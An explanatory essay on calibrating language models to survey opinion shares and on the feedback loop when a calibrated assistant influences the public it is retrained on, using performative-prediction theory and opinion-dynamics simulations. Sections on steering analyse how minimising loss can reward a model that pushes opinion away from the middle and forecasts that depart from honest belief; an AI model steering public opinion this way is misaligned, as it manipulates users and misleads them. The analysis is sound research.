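# Feedback between public opinion and language models calibrated to it

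## What it means to calibrate a language model to public opinion

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. People ask chat assistants, which run on language models, for facts but also for judgments about whether a law is fair, how strict to be with a child, or which risks deserve worry. People disagree on these questions, and researchers can train a model to reproduce the spread of their answers, so that over many conversations it gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen country or group would. This approach appeals to people who don't want one product to push the same opinion on everyone.

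The same property makes feedback possible. If many people consult such a model, its answers may change what they think. The next survey would then record opinions that the model helped to form, and the next version of the model would be calibrated to that survey. This loop might keep a society's opinions from changing, narrow their range, or have very little effect.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this property distributional pluralism. A model has it with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, the model is as likely to give any particular response as that population is. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x), where x is the question, y an answer, M the model and H the humans in the chosen population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also defines an Overton-pluralistic model, which sets out all the reasonable answers in one response,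 and a steerably pluralistic model, which takes on whichever viewpoint someone specifies.

A model with distributional pluralism is calibrated to public opinion, meaning only that how often it outputs each opinion matches the share of the population that holds it. If 30 percent of a population believes something false, a perfectly calibrated model will output the false claim 30 percent of the time.

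### One survey question worked through

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 60 percent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 10 percent want no change.

Total variation distance is the simplest way to score a model against these residents. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the residents' share for each answer: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. This is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. A model that answers 60/30/10 has a distance of 0, and one that always recommends the broad expansion has a distance of ½ (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40.

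The second model, which always gives the majority answer, would be better at guessing the view of a resident picked at random. It would be right 60 percent of the time, while the calibrated model, which draws its answers in the proportions 60/30/10, would be right only 46 percent of the time. Scoring models by how often they guess correctly therefore rewards behaviour that distributional pluralism rules out. Each user of the calibrated model sees only one answer, so one user in ten hears the case for keeping the streets as they are, with no sign that few residents agree.

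A model can be a small distance from the residents and still omit one of their answers. A model that answers 65/35/0 is only 0.10 away from the residents, yet it never gives the answer chosen by one resident in ten. Wu and Bodhwani make this point with a similar example and recommend that researchers check separately for answers the model never gives.

Published results use several measures, and their scales differ enough to mislead. This is how three models score on the street question:

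| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65/35/0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. With M = ½ (P + Q), it equals ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. The table uses natural logarithms. With base 2, the last row would read 0.24 and 0.49, so a score can't be properly interpreted unless its author states the base and whether it is the divergence or the distance. Wasserstein distance suits answers with a natural order, because moving a response from one end of the scale to the other adds more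 to the distance than moving it one step.

None of these measures protects against errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other favouring an option, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model matches the population as a whole exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

### What preference training does to the shares

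Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It predicts best when it gives each continuation a probability proportional to how often it occurs, so as a by-product it matches, to some extent, the opinions of the people who wrote the text. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, largely by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer, an objective that does not reward the model for preserving those proportions.

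Sorensen and colleagues suspected in 2024 that post-training pushes models away from population distributions, and part of their early evidence came from two datasets that have become the standard tests. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues compiled in 2023, contains about 500 questions on contentious subjects from the American Trends Panel, a series of US surveys by the Pew Research Center. Post-trained versions of two early model families resembled the American public less on these questions than the pretrained versions did. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, draws on the World Values Survey and on Pew's surveys abroad. Post-trained models concentrated their probability on a few of its answers, while real respondents' answers were more spread out. In Sorensen and colleagues' own tests on GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and those of American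 respondents rose after post-training, from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The distance fell only for GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire.

Those models are now outdated, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution than the pretrained one in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task unrelated to opinion, about random draws from an urn. All three models were small, at 8 to 14 billion parameters.

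The most useful correction to the early finding came from *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, August 2026), which separated two tasks that earlier studies had tended to treat as one. In emulation, the model answers repeatedly as an individual respondent, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what percentage of people would choose each option. The team gave 59 economics questions from a single Pew survey to three pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version.

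The pretrained models were more accurate at emulation in every comparison, with average total variation distances of 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.37 to 0.46 for their post-trained versions. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans roughly twofold. The ranking mostly reversed at estimation. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo model came within 0.19 of the real shares, and Claude Opus 4.6, which could be tested only on estimation, came within 0.14. Post-training therefore seems to preserve a model's knowledge of public opinion, and often to make it easier to elicit, while making the model's own answers less varied.

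Splitting the probability evenly among the options scores 0.27 on the same questions, so even the better emulators barely beat an even guess on this measure. They do better on Wasserstein distance, which treats near misses as smaller errors. Another caution is that the survey dates from 2019, while the models learned from text written years later.

An assistant that says about 60 percent of residents favour the expansion is reporting a poll. An assistant that recommends the expansion to six users in ten, and something else to the other four, is distributionally pluralistic. The distinction matters for the feedback loop because the two could influence people quite differently, and an assistant that is good at the first is not necessarily good at the second.

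### How researchers calibrate a model, and how close they get

Training on surveys is the most direct method. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 questions with the response shares of many American subpopulations. They give the model a question and a description of a group, read off the probability it assigns to each answer, and train it to bring those probabilities closer to the group's real shares. The penalty they chose, a form of Kullback-Leibler divergence, is heaviest when the model assigns low probability to an answer that many people give.

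They also supplied two reference points that most papers lack. On OpinionQA, an even split among the options has a Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the real shares, while a fresh sample of human respondents has a distance of 0.031, since no two samples agree exactly. The best prompt brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.138, and training brought it to 0.094. Prompting therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between an even split and a fresh human sample, and training closed a little under three fifths. The trained model did about as well on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs and which was not in the training data.

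A method that takes less computation leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) collected the shares that 15 models produced for survey questions, paired them with the real shares, and fitted a regression from one to the other. If a model regularly puts 60 percent on an answer that 25 percent of people choose, the regression lowers its figure. The correction raised agreement in about 95 percent of the settings, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale derived from Wasserstein distance, and one to ten survey distributions were enough. The usual approach of telling the model to imagine a person of a certain age, sex or religion gave no reliable improvement. The correction also made the fit worse for some groups. Corrected scores averaged around 85, which is less impressive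 than it sounds because the model that always recommends broad expansion would score 75 on the street question.

Pollsters use demographic weights to make their sample resemble the population. A method that predicts opinion group by group also needs weights to combine its predictions. The natural formula is a weighted average: P_H(y | x) = Σ w_g P_H(y | x, g), where w_g is the share of the population in group g. If the prediction for each group were exact, this average would be exact for the whole population.

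*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method of this kind that works at inference time, when the model answers, and needs no training on opinion data. For each question and country, a language model selects the relevant demographic attributes, always age and gender, sometimes with education, religion or ethnicity. The method then uses public statistics to roughly estimate the size of each combination, on the convenient but false assumption that the attributes are independent. For every plausible combination, the model writes a persona and several different perspectives that such a person might hold, and a model predicts the answer shares from each perspective. The method averages these predictions within groups and then across them to get the estimate for the country.

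Across four open-weight models, the method's best version reached Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.27 to 0.29 on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the same models were told only which country to represent. Much of the gain came from writing several perspectives per group. In the one model chosen for a closer check, using a single perspective raised the error from 0.21 to 0.31 on the countries with respondent-level data.

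Equal weights for all groups did slightly better than population weights. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for the groups with larger weights, so population weighting amplified the worst predictions. Equal weighting reduces the effect of those errors, but it doesn't match the makeup of any real electorate.

In their 2024 tests, Sorensen and colleagues measured a distance of 0.26 between American and Japanese respondents on GlobalOpinionQA. If the two papers' figures are comparable, the 0.27 error of a current inference-time method in predicting a country's answers is about as large as the difference between Americans and Japanese. Training on opinion shares can do better, but not dependably. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a fine-tuning method by Cao and colleagues reduced one model's distance to 0.22 but left another's at 0.54, worse than plain prompting.

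*Spectrum Tuning* replaces ordinary post-training with training on more than 90 tasks in which many different outputs are valid. Its version of Gemma 3 had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.077 on GlobalOpinionQA, against 0.094 for the pretrained model and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned one. Taking the square root of 0.077 gives a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.28, which is similar to the result of *Demographic Pluralism*. Across all 21 comparisons, the method beat the pretrained model in 10, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. Sorensen and colleagues did not optimise their models for chat.

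### The loop

The 2024 roadmap lists several drawbacks of distributional pluralism. A calibrated model often repeats common opinions, even harmful ones. Someone has to choose the population, and the choice is not obvious for a general assistant with users everywhere. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how people's answers are distributed. Randomness is also unwelcome when a developer needs tight control of a model's behaviour. These points all take the population's opinions as given, and the roadmap does not list the possibility that the model might change them.

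That possibility has four steps:

1. Pollsters measure how a population answers a set of questions.
2. Developers train or adjust a model until its answers match those shares.
3. The developers deploy the model, and members of the same population consult it.
4. Pollsters measure opinion again, and the developers calibrate the next model to the new figures.

In the street example, suppose one resident in ten adopts the model's answer and the other nine keep their own view. A perfectly calibrated model leaves the shares at 60/30/10, because the changes in individual views cancel out. A model that always gives the majority answer shifts the shares to 64/27/9 by the next survey, and the next model starts from those shares. Calibration therefore removes one danger, that successive models keep enlarging the majority.

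A calibrated model can also hold back a change in public opinion. Suppose a new traffic study comes out and residents, left to themselves, would now split 50/40/10. A model that still answers 60/30/10 pulls the survey result back to 51/39/10. This one-point effect is small, but it takes mathematics to determine whether such effects fade or build up over repeated rounds, and whether retraining ever reaches a stable point, which is a model that further retraining leaves unchanged.

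Only the first two steps exist today. Large surveys run regularly, and the methods above turn their results into calibrated models, though rough ones. The third step is missing because researchers build these models mainly to simulate surveys. Suh and colleagues intend theirs for pilot-testing questionnaires and deciding which groups to sample more heavily, and they present it as an aid to pollsters, not a replacement for respondents. Wu and colleagues likewise warn against using their estimates in place of surveys or consultation. A model that a polling team consults in private is unlikely to sway the public, although it could affect which questions the public gets asked.

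None of these papers identifies a widely used assistant that its developer has calibrated to opinion shares. One may still exist, since companies need not publish how they train a model to handle contested questions. The available measurements suggest that ordinary assistants are not close to being calibrated. When Kambhatla and colleagues sampled repeated answers from Claude 3.5, a commercial model since superseded, its agreement with survey shares averaged 61 on their 100-point scale, compared with 85 when they asked it to state the shares. Grief-Albert and colleagues later described the same gap. It also shows that a developer who wanted a calibrated assistant could start by asking the model for its estimate of the shares, correcting that estimate with a little survey data, and drawing the answer at random from the corrected shares. Sorensen (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Steps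 Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, expects that with larger models and more data, pluralistic models could replace today's chat models in many applications where pluralism matters.

For now, the complete loop is still hypothetical, so direct evidence about it has to come from theory and from simulations in which a researcher specifies a calibrated model and a population that listens to it. Experiments and usage data on ordinary assistants can show whether a model's answers change what people think or write, but they apply to a calibrated model only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on an important point, the direction of influence. An assistant that gives nearly everyone the same answer pushes a population in one direction, whereas a calibrated assistant would push different users in different directions, in proportion to opinions the population already holds.

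## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

### Whether a published forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting is impossible, because people act on an authoritative forecast and so change what it describes. Two papers from 1954 gave a formal reply, analysing whether a forecaster can publish a number that comes true even though people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with market prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect).

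Let R(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate receives after a forecaster publishes the forecast p. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of R. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 percent or higher than a forecast of 100 percent, so the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line where result equals forecast, and ends on or below it. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the graph must meet the diagonal at some forecast, and that forecast comes true. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents this as a drawing exercise in which no unbroken line can cross the square from left to right without touching the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

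Suppose a candidate has 52 percent support, and every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50 lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points, because supporters relax and stay home. If a forecaster publishes 52, the candidate gets 49 percent and loses, so the forecast names the wrong winner. A forecast of 50.8 would be accurate, because it would lower the result by 1.2 points, from 52 to 50.8.

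The proof shows that such a number exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know all of R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Trial and error may not help. If the forecaster in the example starts at 52 and publishes each result as the next forecast, the results are 49, 53.5 and 46.75, and they swing further each time. The proof also assumes continuity, which fails if many voters switch at the same threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

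Several different forecasts may also each come true if published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and depositors who read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Given how they assume depositors respond, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be accurate. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the latest risk, the forecast would settle at 10 percent if it started below 60, and at 90 percent if it started above 60. A perfectly accurate forecast can therefore still determine whether the bank survives.

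### Retraining, stable points and optimal points

The 1954 papers concern one number that everybody sees. A language model gives separate answers to separate people, and any effect it has on public opinion is the sum of its effects on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a framework that covers this case. Its main device is the distribution map, D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D(θ) is the data that the world produces once people use that model. For a model calibrated to opinion, D(θ) would be the answers that pollsters collect from a public that consults the model.

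A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), scores how badly the model does on a data point z. In each round of retraining, the developer picks the model with the lowest average loss on data that the previous model helped to produce:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

At a stable point, this step returns the same model. The optimal point is the model that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ), the data that using the model produces. Finding the optimal point is harder than finding a stable one because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to score them.

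Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 60 percent chance when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.3 points. The stable forecast is 64.3 percent, which is also the chance of heads it produces. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is 75 percent, although the chance of heads is then only 67.5 percent. Its average loss is still lower than the stable forecast's, 0.225 against 0.230, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

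A developer can check for stability by collecting fresh data and retraining once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking for optimality is much harder, because the developer would have to know how every alternative model would perform on the data that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model.

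Retraining reaches a stable point if the world's reaction to the model is weak enough, and Perdomo and colleagues gave a precise condition in three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift, in Wasserstein distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model, the more firmly the data fix which model is best.
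- Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. It limits how hard a shift in the data can push the best model.

If two deployed models differ by one unit, their retrained successors differ by at most εβ/γ. When ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most that factor. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can flip between two extreme models forever, however weak the influence. If an event always happens when the forecast is below 50 percent and never happens otherwise, no stable point exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 100 percent.

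For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that sensitivity is below 1. The underdog election violates this condition because voters react by 1.5 points to each point of forecast. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a large neural network, because the network's loss is not convex in its parameters. It fits better if we treat the model as a table of answer shares and assume that training gets each share right.

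### Opinion as a weighted average

For a question with two answers, the simplest version of the loop is

next opinion = (1 − r) × independent opinion + r × model output.

Independent opinion is the share of people who would say yes without the model's influence, and the feedback strength r is the weight of the model's output. Sensitivity in this case equals r, so retraining converges whenever r is below 1. If each new model exactly matches the latest survey, opinion converges to independent opinion for any r below 1. The value of r affects only the speed, because each round leaves a fraction r of the gap between current and independent opinion.

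Now let independent opinion be 40 percent, and let the model always read 5 points high, so that a survey result of 40 percent yields a model that answers yes 45 percent of the time. Opinion stops moving at

independent opinion + bias × r / (1 − r),

which is 41.25 percent for r = 0.2 and 60 percent for r = 0.8. In the second case a constant error of 5 points has turned a minority view into a clear majority. Five points is not a large error by present standards, since even Claude Opus 4.6 missed the real shares by 14 points on average in Grief-Albert and colleagues' test.

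| Rounds | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.2, no independent opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 41 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 41.2 | 47.2 | 42 |
| 5 | 41.25 | 53.4 | 45 |
| 10 | 41.25 | 57.9 | 50 |
| 20 | 41.25 | 59.8 | 60 |

Surveys alone can't show what caused the rise in the r = 0.8 column. Suppose the model has no bias, but independent opinion jumps from 40 to 60 percent because people have learned something new. With r = 0.8, the surveys would again show 44, then 47.2, and so on, because the two equations are identical. The same polls could therefore reflect either a real change of mind that an accurate model is slowing down or a change that a biased model is creating. An auditor who also compared the model with the polls could tell the two cases apart, since only the biased model would show an error.

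That check fails for the population in the last column, whose members keep no independent opinion. They start each round from their current view and move a fraction r of the way towards the model. As in the street example, an exactly calibrated model leaves the shares unchanged, so every distribution is a stable point. The biased model raises agreement by 1 point a round at r = 0.2, and agreement keeps rising until it is almost universal.

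Suppose the developer discovers the bias after ten rounds and removes it. Opinion stands at 50 percent, the corrected model answers yes half the time, and later surveys match its answers. An audit finds no error, although the earlier models added 10 of those 50 points, so calibration alone cannot show whether a model has moved opinion. In a population with an independent opinion of 40 percent, the correction would have let opinion fall back toward that level.

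Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reached a similar conclusion for a much wider class of reactions. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn forecasts that pass a chosen collection of calibration tests, however people react to them, even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in the reaction. Randomising makes this possible. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 100 percent, a forecaster can toss a coin to choose between forecasting 50 percent and slightly less. The event then happens half the time, about as often as forecast. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes, and in some cases have the highest error of any available model, even though someone who saw only the resulting data might think they were accurate and had no influence.

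Real surveys also add noise. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, showed that retraining on samples of a fixed size never quite settles. Their formula implies that with r = 0.8 and surveys of 1,000 people, the model would keep fluctuating around its stable value by about 2.6 percentage points, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about 1.5. Where people have no independent opinion, nothing corrects the errors, so they accumulate as a random walk.

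### When lower error rewards steering

Retraining takes the latest survey as given. A developer could instead judge models by their loss on the survey taken after release, which an optimal point minimises. The usual training loss for language models is log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. Suppose that independent opinion is 50 percent and r = 0.6. A model that predicts 50 percent leaves opinion at 50 percent and has a log loss of 0.693. A model that predicts 80 percent moves opinion to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 percent and has a log loss of about 0.667. The second model's prediction is 12 points too high, but its loss is lower because it has made an evenly divided public more predictable.

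Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering error after deployment. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means shifting the data towards a distribution that is easier to fit. On the original, evenly split public, a prediction of 80 percent would have a log loss of 0.916, which is worse than the loss from predicting 50 percent. The shift in opinion then lowers the loss by 0.250, which more than offsets that increase.

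The best prediction in this example is about 83.5 percent, which moves opinion to 70 percent. A prediction of 16.5 percent scores equally well and moves opinion to 30 percent. A developer who minimised loss after deployment would therefore have a reason to push public opinion away from the middle, but nothing in the public's own views would favour one direction over the other.

In this example, steering lowers the log loss only if r exceeds one half. If the prediction differs from 50 percent by a small amount d, expressed as a fraction, the loss changes by roughly 2(1 − 2r)d², which is negative only above that threshold. At r = 0.4, predicting 80 percent moves opinion to 62 percent and raises the loss to 0.750.

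The safety limit of one half applies only when independent opinion is evenly split. If independent opinion is 60 percent, a slight exaggeration lowers log loss at any positive r. At r = 0.2, the lowest log loss comes from predicting 63.1 percent, which moves opinion to 60.6. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a more general result for proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities when forecasts have no influence and include log loss with the sign reversed. They showed that when forecasts do have influence, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the belief the forecaster would hold after making it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. For questions with two outcomes, they could design scores that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but they proved that their bounds on the error cannot be made arbitrarily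 small for three or more outcomes.

Kabra and Patel's results help explain where the incentive comes from. They showed that stable and optimal points coincide when a model shifts only the average of the data, provided that the loss is a form of squared error and the model's influence is not too strong. When the model also changes the spread, the two points can differ. For a yes-or-no question, the average determines the spread, since answers vary most at an even split and not at all when everyone agrees. Kabra and Patel propose a penalty on the model's parameters that makes retraining converge to the optimal point. This is useful for a lender that wants accurate forecasts of default, but in a model of public opinion it would automate the steering of opinion.

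Ordinary retraining on survey data doesn't create this incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that stable points are honest forecasts by their definition, and that repeated retraining, gradient descent on the latest data, and prediction markets all lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. The risk would come from practices such as releasing several versions of an assistant to different regions and keeping the one that best fits the next regional survey, even if nobody involved intended to influence opinion.

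### What survives strong feedback

The two weights in the weighted average add up to 1. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) drops that restriction and studies what happens when a model's influence is very strong. Let s be a stable signal, a part of the outcome that does not depend on any model, and let m be the deployed model's prediction. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is w × s + c × m, where w is the signal's weight and c is a feedback coefficient that can exceed 1. The earlier equation is the special case where c = r and w = 1 − r. One of Hardt's examples is a video site, where viewing time depends on a video's quality and on how prominently the site displays it, which depends on the predicted viewing time.

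The developer retrains with squared error plus a penalty of δ × m², which pulls predictions towards zero. Each round then follows an affine recursion, which means that it multiplies the old prediction by a constant and adds another:

mₜ₊₁ = (w × s + c × mₜ) / (1 + δ).

The distance to the stable point changes by a factor of c / (1 + δ) each round. Retraining therefore converges if the size of c is below 1 + δ, and it ends at w × s / (1 + δ − c). Developers normally add penalties like this, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Here the penalty also damps the feedback, and a large enough δ makes retraining converge however large c is.

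Suppose independent opinion is 60 percent yes, or 10 points above an even split, with w = 1 and c = 1.5. With no penalty, a model that starts at zero points predicts 10, then 25, then 47.5, and its next prediction would exceed 100 percent. With δ = 1, the model settles at 20 points, or 70 percent. With δ = 2, it settles at 6.7 points, or 56.7 percent. Yes stays ahead under both penalties, but the size of its lead depends on a setting that the developer chose for technical reasons.

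According to Hardt, retraining finds the direction of the stable signal, such as the ranking of alternatives, but not its absolute size. A site that only needs a ranking can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, and Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the right direction however strong the positive feedback is. But a model calibrated to opinion has to get the size right, because a ranking doesn't distinguish a society split 55 to 45 from one split 95 to 5.

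Even the ranking of proposals is sure to be preserved only if feedback is equally strong for all of them. Suppose one proposal has an independent lead of 10 points with c = 0.2, and another has a lead of 8 points with c = 0.5, perhaps because people consult the assistant about it more often. With w = 1 and no penalty, the first settles at 12.5 points and the second at 16, so the less popular proposal comes out ahead. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the stable point may then no longer lie in the direction of the signal.

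A second version of the model keeps shares between 0 and 100 percent by working in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no. If the log-odds of the next answer equal the log-odds of independent opinion plus c times the language model's log-odds, and the developer trains with log loss, retraining follows the same recursion. For c below 1, it converges to the independent log-odds divided by 1 − c. An independent majority of 60 percent has odds of 3 to 2. At c = 0.5, the log-odds double, which squares the odds to 9 to 4, a majority of about 69 percent. At c = 0.8, the majority would be 88 percent.

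Hardt proves the same for questions with several answers. In the car-free streets example, with independent shares of 60/30/10 and c = 0.5, opinion would settle at about 78/20/2. The model would then match the residents exactly, and support for the present arrangement would have fallen from 10% to about 2%.

This seems to contradict the weighted average, where an exactly calibrated model causes no lasting distortion of the shares. The results differ because the two versions make different assumptions about people, not because one uses logarithms. If the weights on the log-odds added up to 1, the 60 percent majority would stay at 60. In the weighted average, the model's answer replaces part of a person's own judgement, while in the log-odds example people add it to their full judgement as if it were new evidence. A model that learned its answers from the public has little new evidence to offer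 on whether streets should be car-free, so people who treat it this way count each other's opinions twice. Experiments are needed to find out which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer could differ between users.

The two assumptions also lead to opposite results when the feedback coefficient is exactly 1. If some stable signal remains and the developer applies no penalty, each round adds the signal again, and no stable point exists. If the signal has no weight, the model learns only from its own output and doesn't change. Hardt finds this second result in an idealised model of language-model training with unlimited data, and also finds that a steady share of fresh human text is enough to restore convergence.

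### Whether there is an independent opinion to return to

Hardt's theorems assume a stable signal but don't show that public opinion contains one. The assumption is more plausible for some questions than for others. For example, residents of a busy street hear the traffic every night, whatever an assistant tells other people about it, but someone who has never thought about the regulation of gene editing may have very little to say about it before asking an assistant.

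Some questions may not have an independent answer, even in principle. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not, because the public forecast creates the expectation that then comes true. Some political choices work this way, such as whether to support a small party that needs other supporters. A survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, found that people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining, and found no underdog effect. This shows that reported support has some influence on voters, but it doesn't show that they have no views of their own.

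A signal can also be too weak to matter much. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 percent on a platform's ranking and 10 percent on the quality of the item. Hardt concludes that repeated retraining will still settle on quality, which holds if the model makes no constant error of its own. With r = 0.9, independent opinion at 40 percent and the same 5-point bias as before, opinion settles at 85 percent. This happens because a constant error has the same mathematical effect in the recursion as a stable signal. Each round adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 points from independent opinion and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points from the bias, so retraining reliably converges to a value that reflects the error more than independent opinion.

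The most doubtful part of the assumption is that independent opinion stays independent. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic framework, the world's response to a model doesn't depend on which models were deployed before it. Hardt allows the signal to change over time and proves that the influence of the starting model still fades if feedback is weak enough. But the proof compares two histories with the same sequence of signals, so it doesn't cover a signal that earlier models have altered. For example, people may come to regard an answer they first got from an assistant as their own, and teach it to their children.

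The weighted average gives a different result if people gradually absorb the opinions they state. Suppose their independent opinion moves a tenth of the way toward what they say each round. With r = 0.2 and the 5-point bias, opinion no longer stops at 41.25 percent. It soon settles into a steady climb of about 0.11 points a round, or one point every nine rounds, until it nears the ceiling. A smaller fraction slows the climb but doesn't stop it.

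## Models and simulations of populations that consult one system

Models that simulate people individually can show a public's members growing more alike while their average opinion stays the same, which equations that follow only the average can't do. They also account for people talking to each other between surveys.

### A platform that predicts each person separately

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, combined performative prediction with an older model of how friends influence one another. Each person in their model holds an opinion between 0 and 1, say from complete opposition to a law to complete support for it. Each also has a fixed independent opinion. One round has three steps:

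1. The platform shows each person content that matches its prediction of that person's opinion. The person's starting opinion becomes (1 − r) × independent opinion + r × prediction.
2. Friends talk, many times over. Each time, a person's opinion becomes (1 − a) × starting opinion + a × the average opinion of that person's friends, where a is openness to friends.
3. The platform observes the opinions that people now express and retrains. In the main version, its next prediction for each person is exactly what that person last expressed.

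The second step is the Friedkin-Johnsen model from 1990. On its own, it produces lasting disagreement because people keep returning to their initial opinions.

Suppose two friends have independent opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, and a is 0.5. Without a platform, their opinions after talking are 0.4 and 0.6. A platform then learns those opinions and predicts them. If r is 0.5, the friends start their next conversations at 0.3 and 0.7 and end them at about 0.43 and 0.57. After more rounds their opinions settle at 0.44 and 0.56, or at about 0.49 and 0.51 if r is 0.9.

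Wu and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever everyone has the same number of friends and the same values of r and a. The average opinion then equals the average independent opinion, and the variance falls as r rises. They also proved that on any connected network where everyone is partly open to friends, opinions approach consensus as r approaches 1.

The consensus can differ from the average of people's independent opinions. If everyone is equally open to friends, the equations weight each person by their number of friends. For example, if one supporter of the law has three friends, all opponents with no other friends, the average independent opinion is 0.25. The consensus is 0.5, because the supporter has three friends and each opponent has one, which gives the supporter as much weight as the three opponents combined.

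These results depend on conversation. If a is 0, every person returns to their own independent opinion for any r below 1, so accurate personal predictions change nothing. The platform homogenizes views because it stores the outcome of one round of conversation and feeds it into the next, which gradually weakens the influence of independent opinion.

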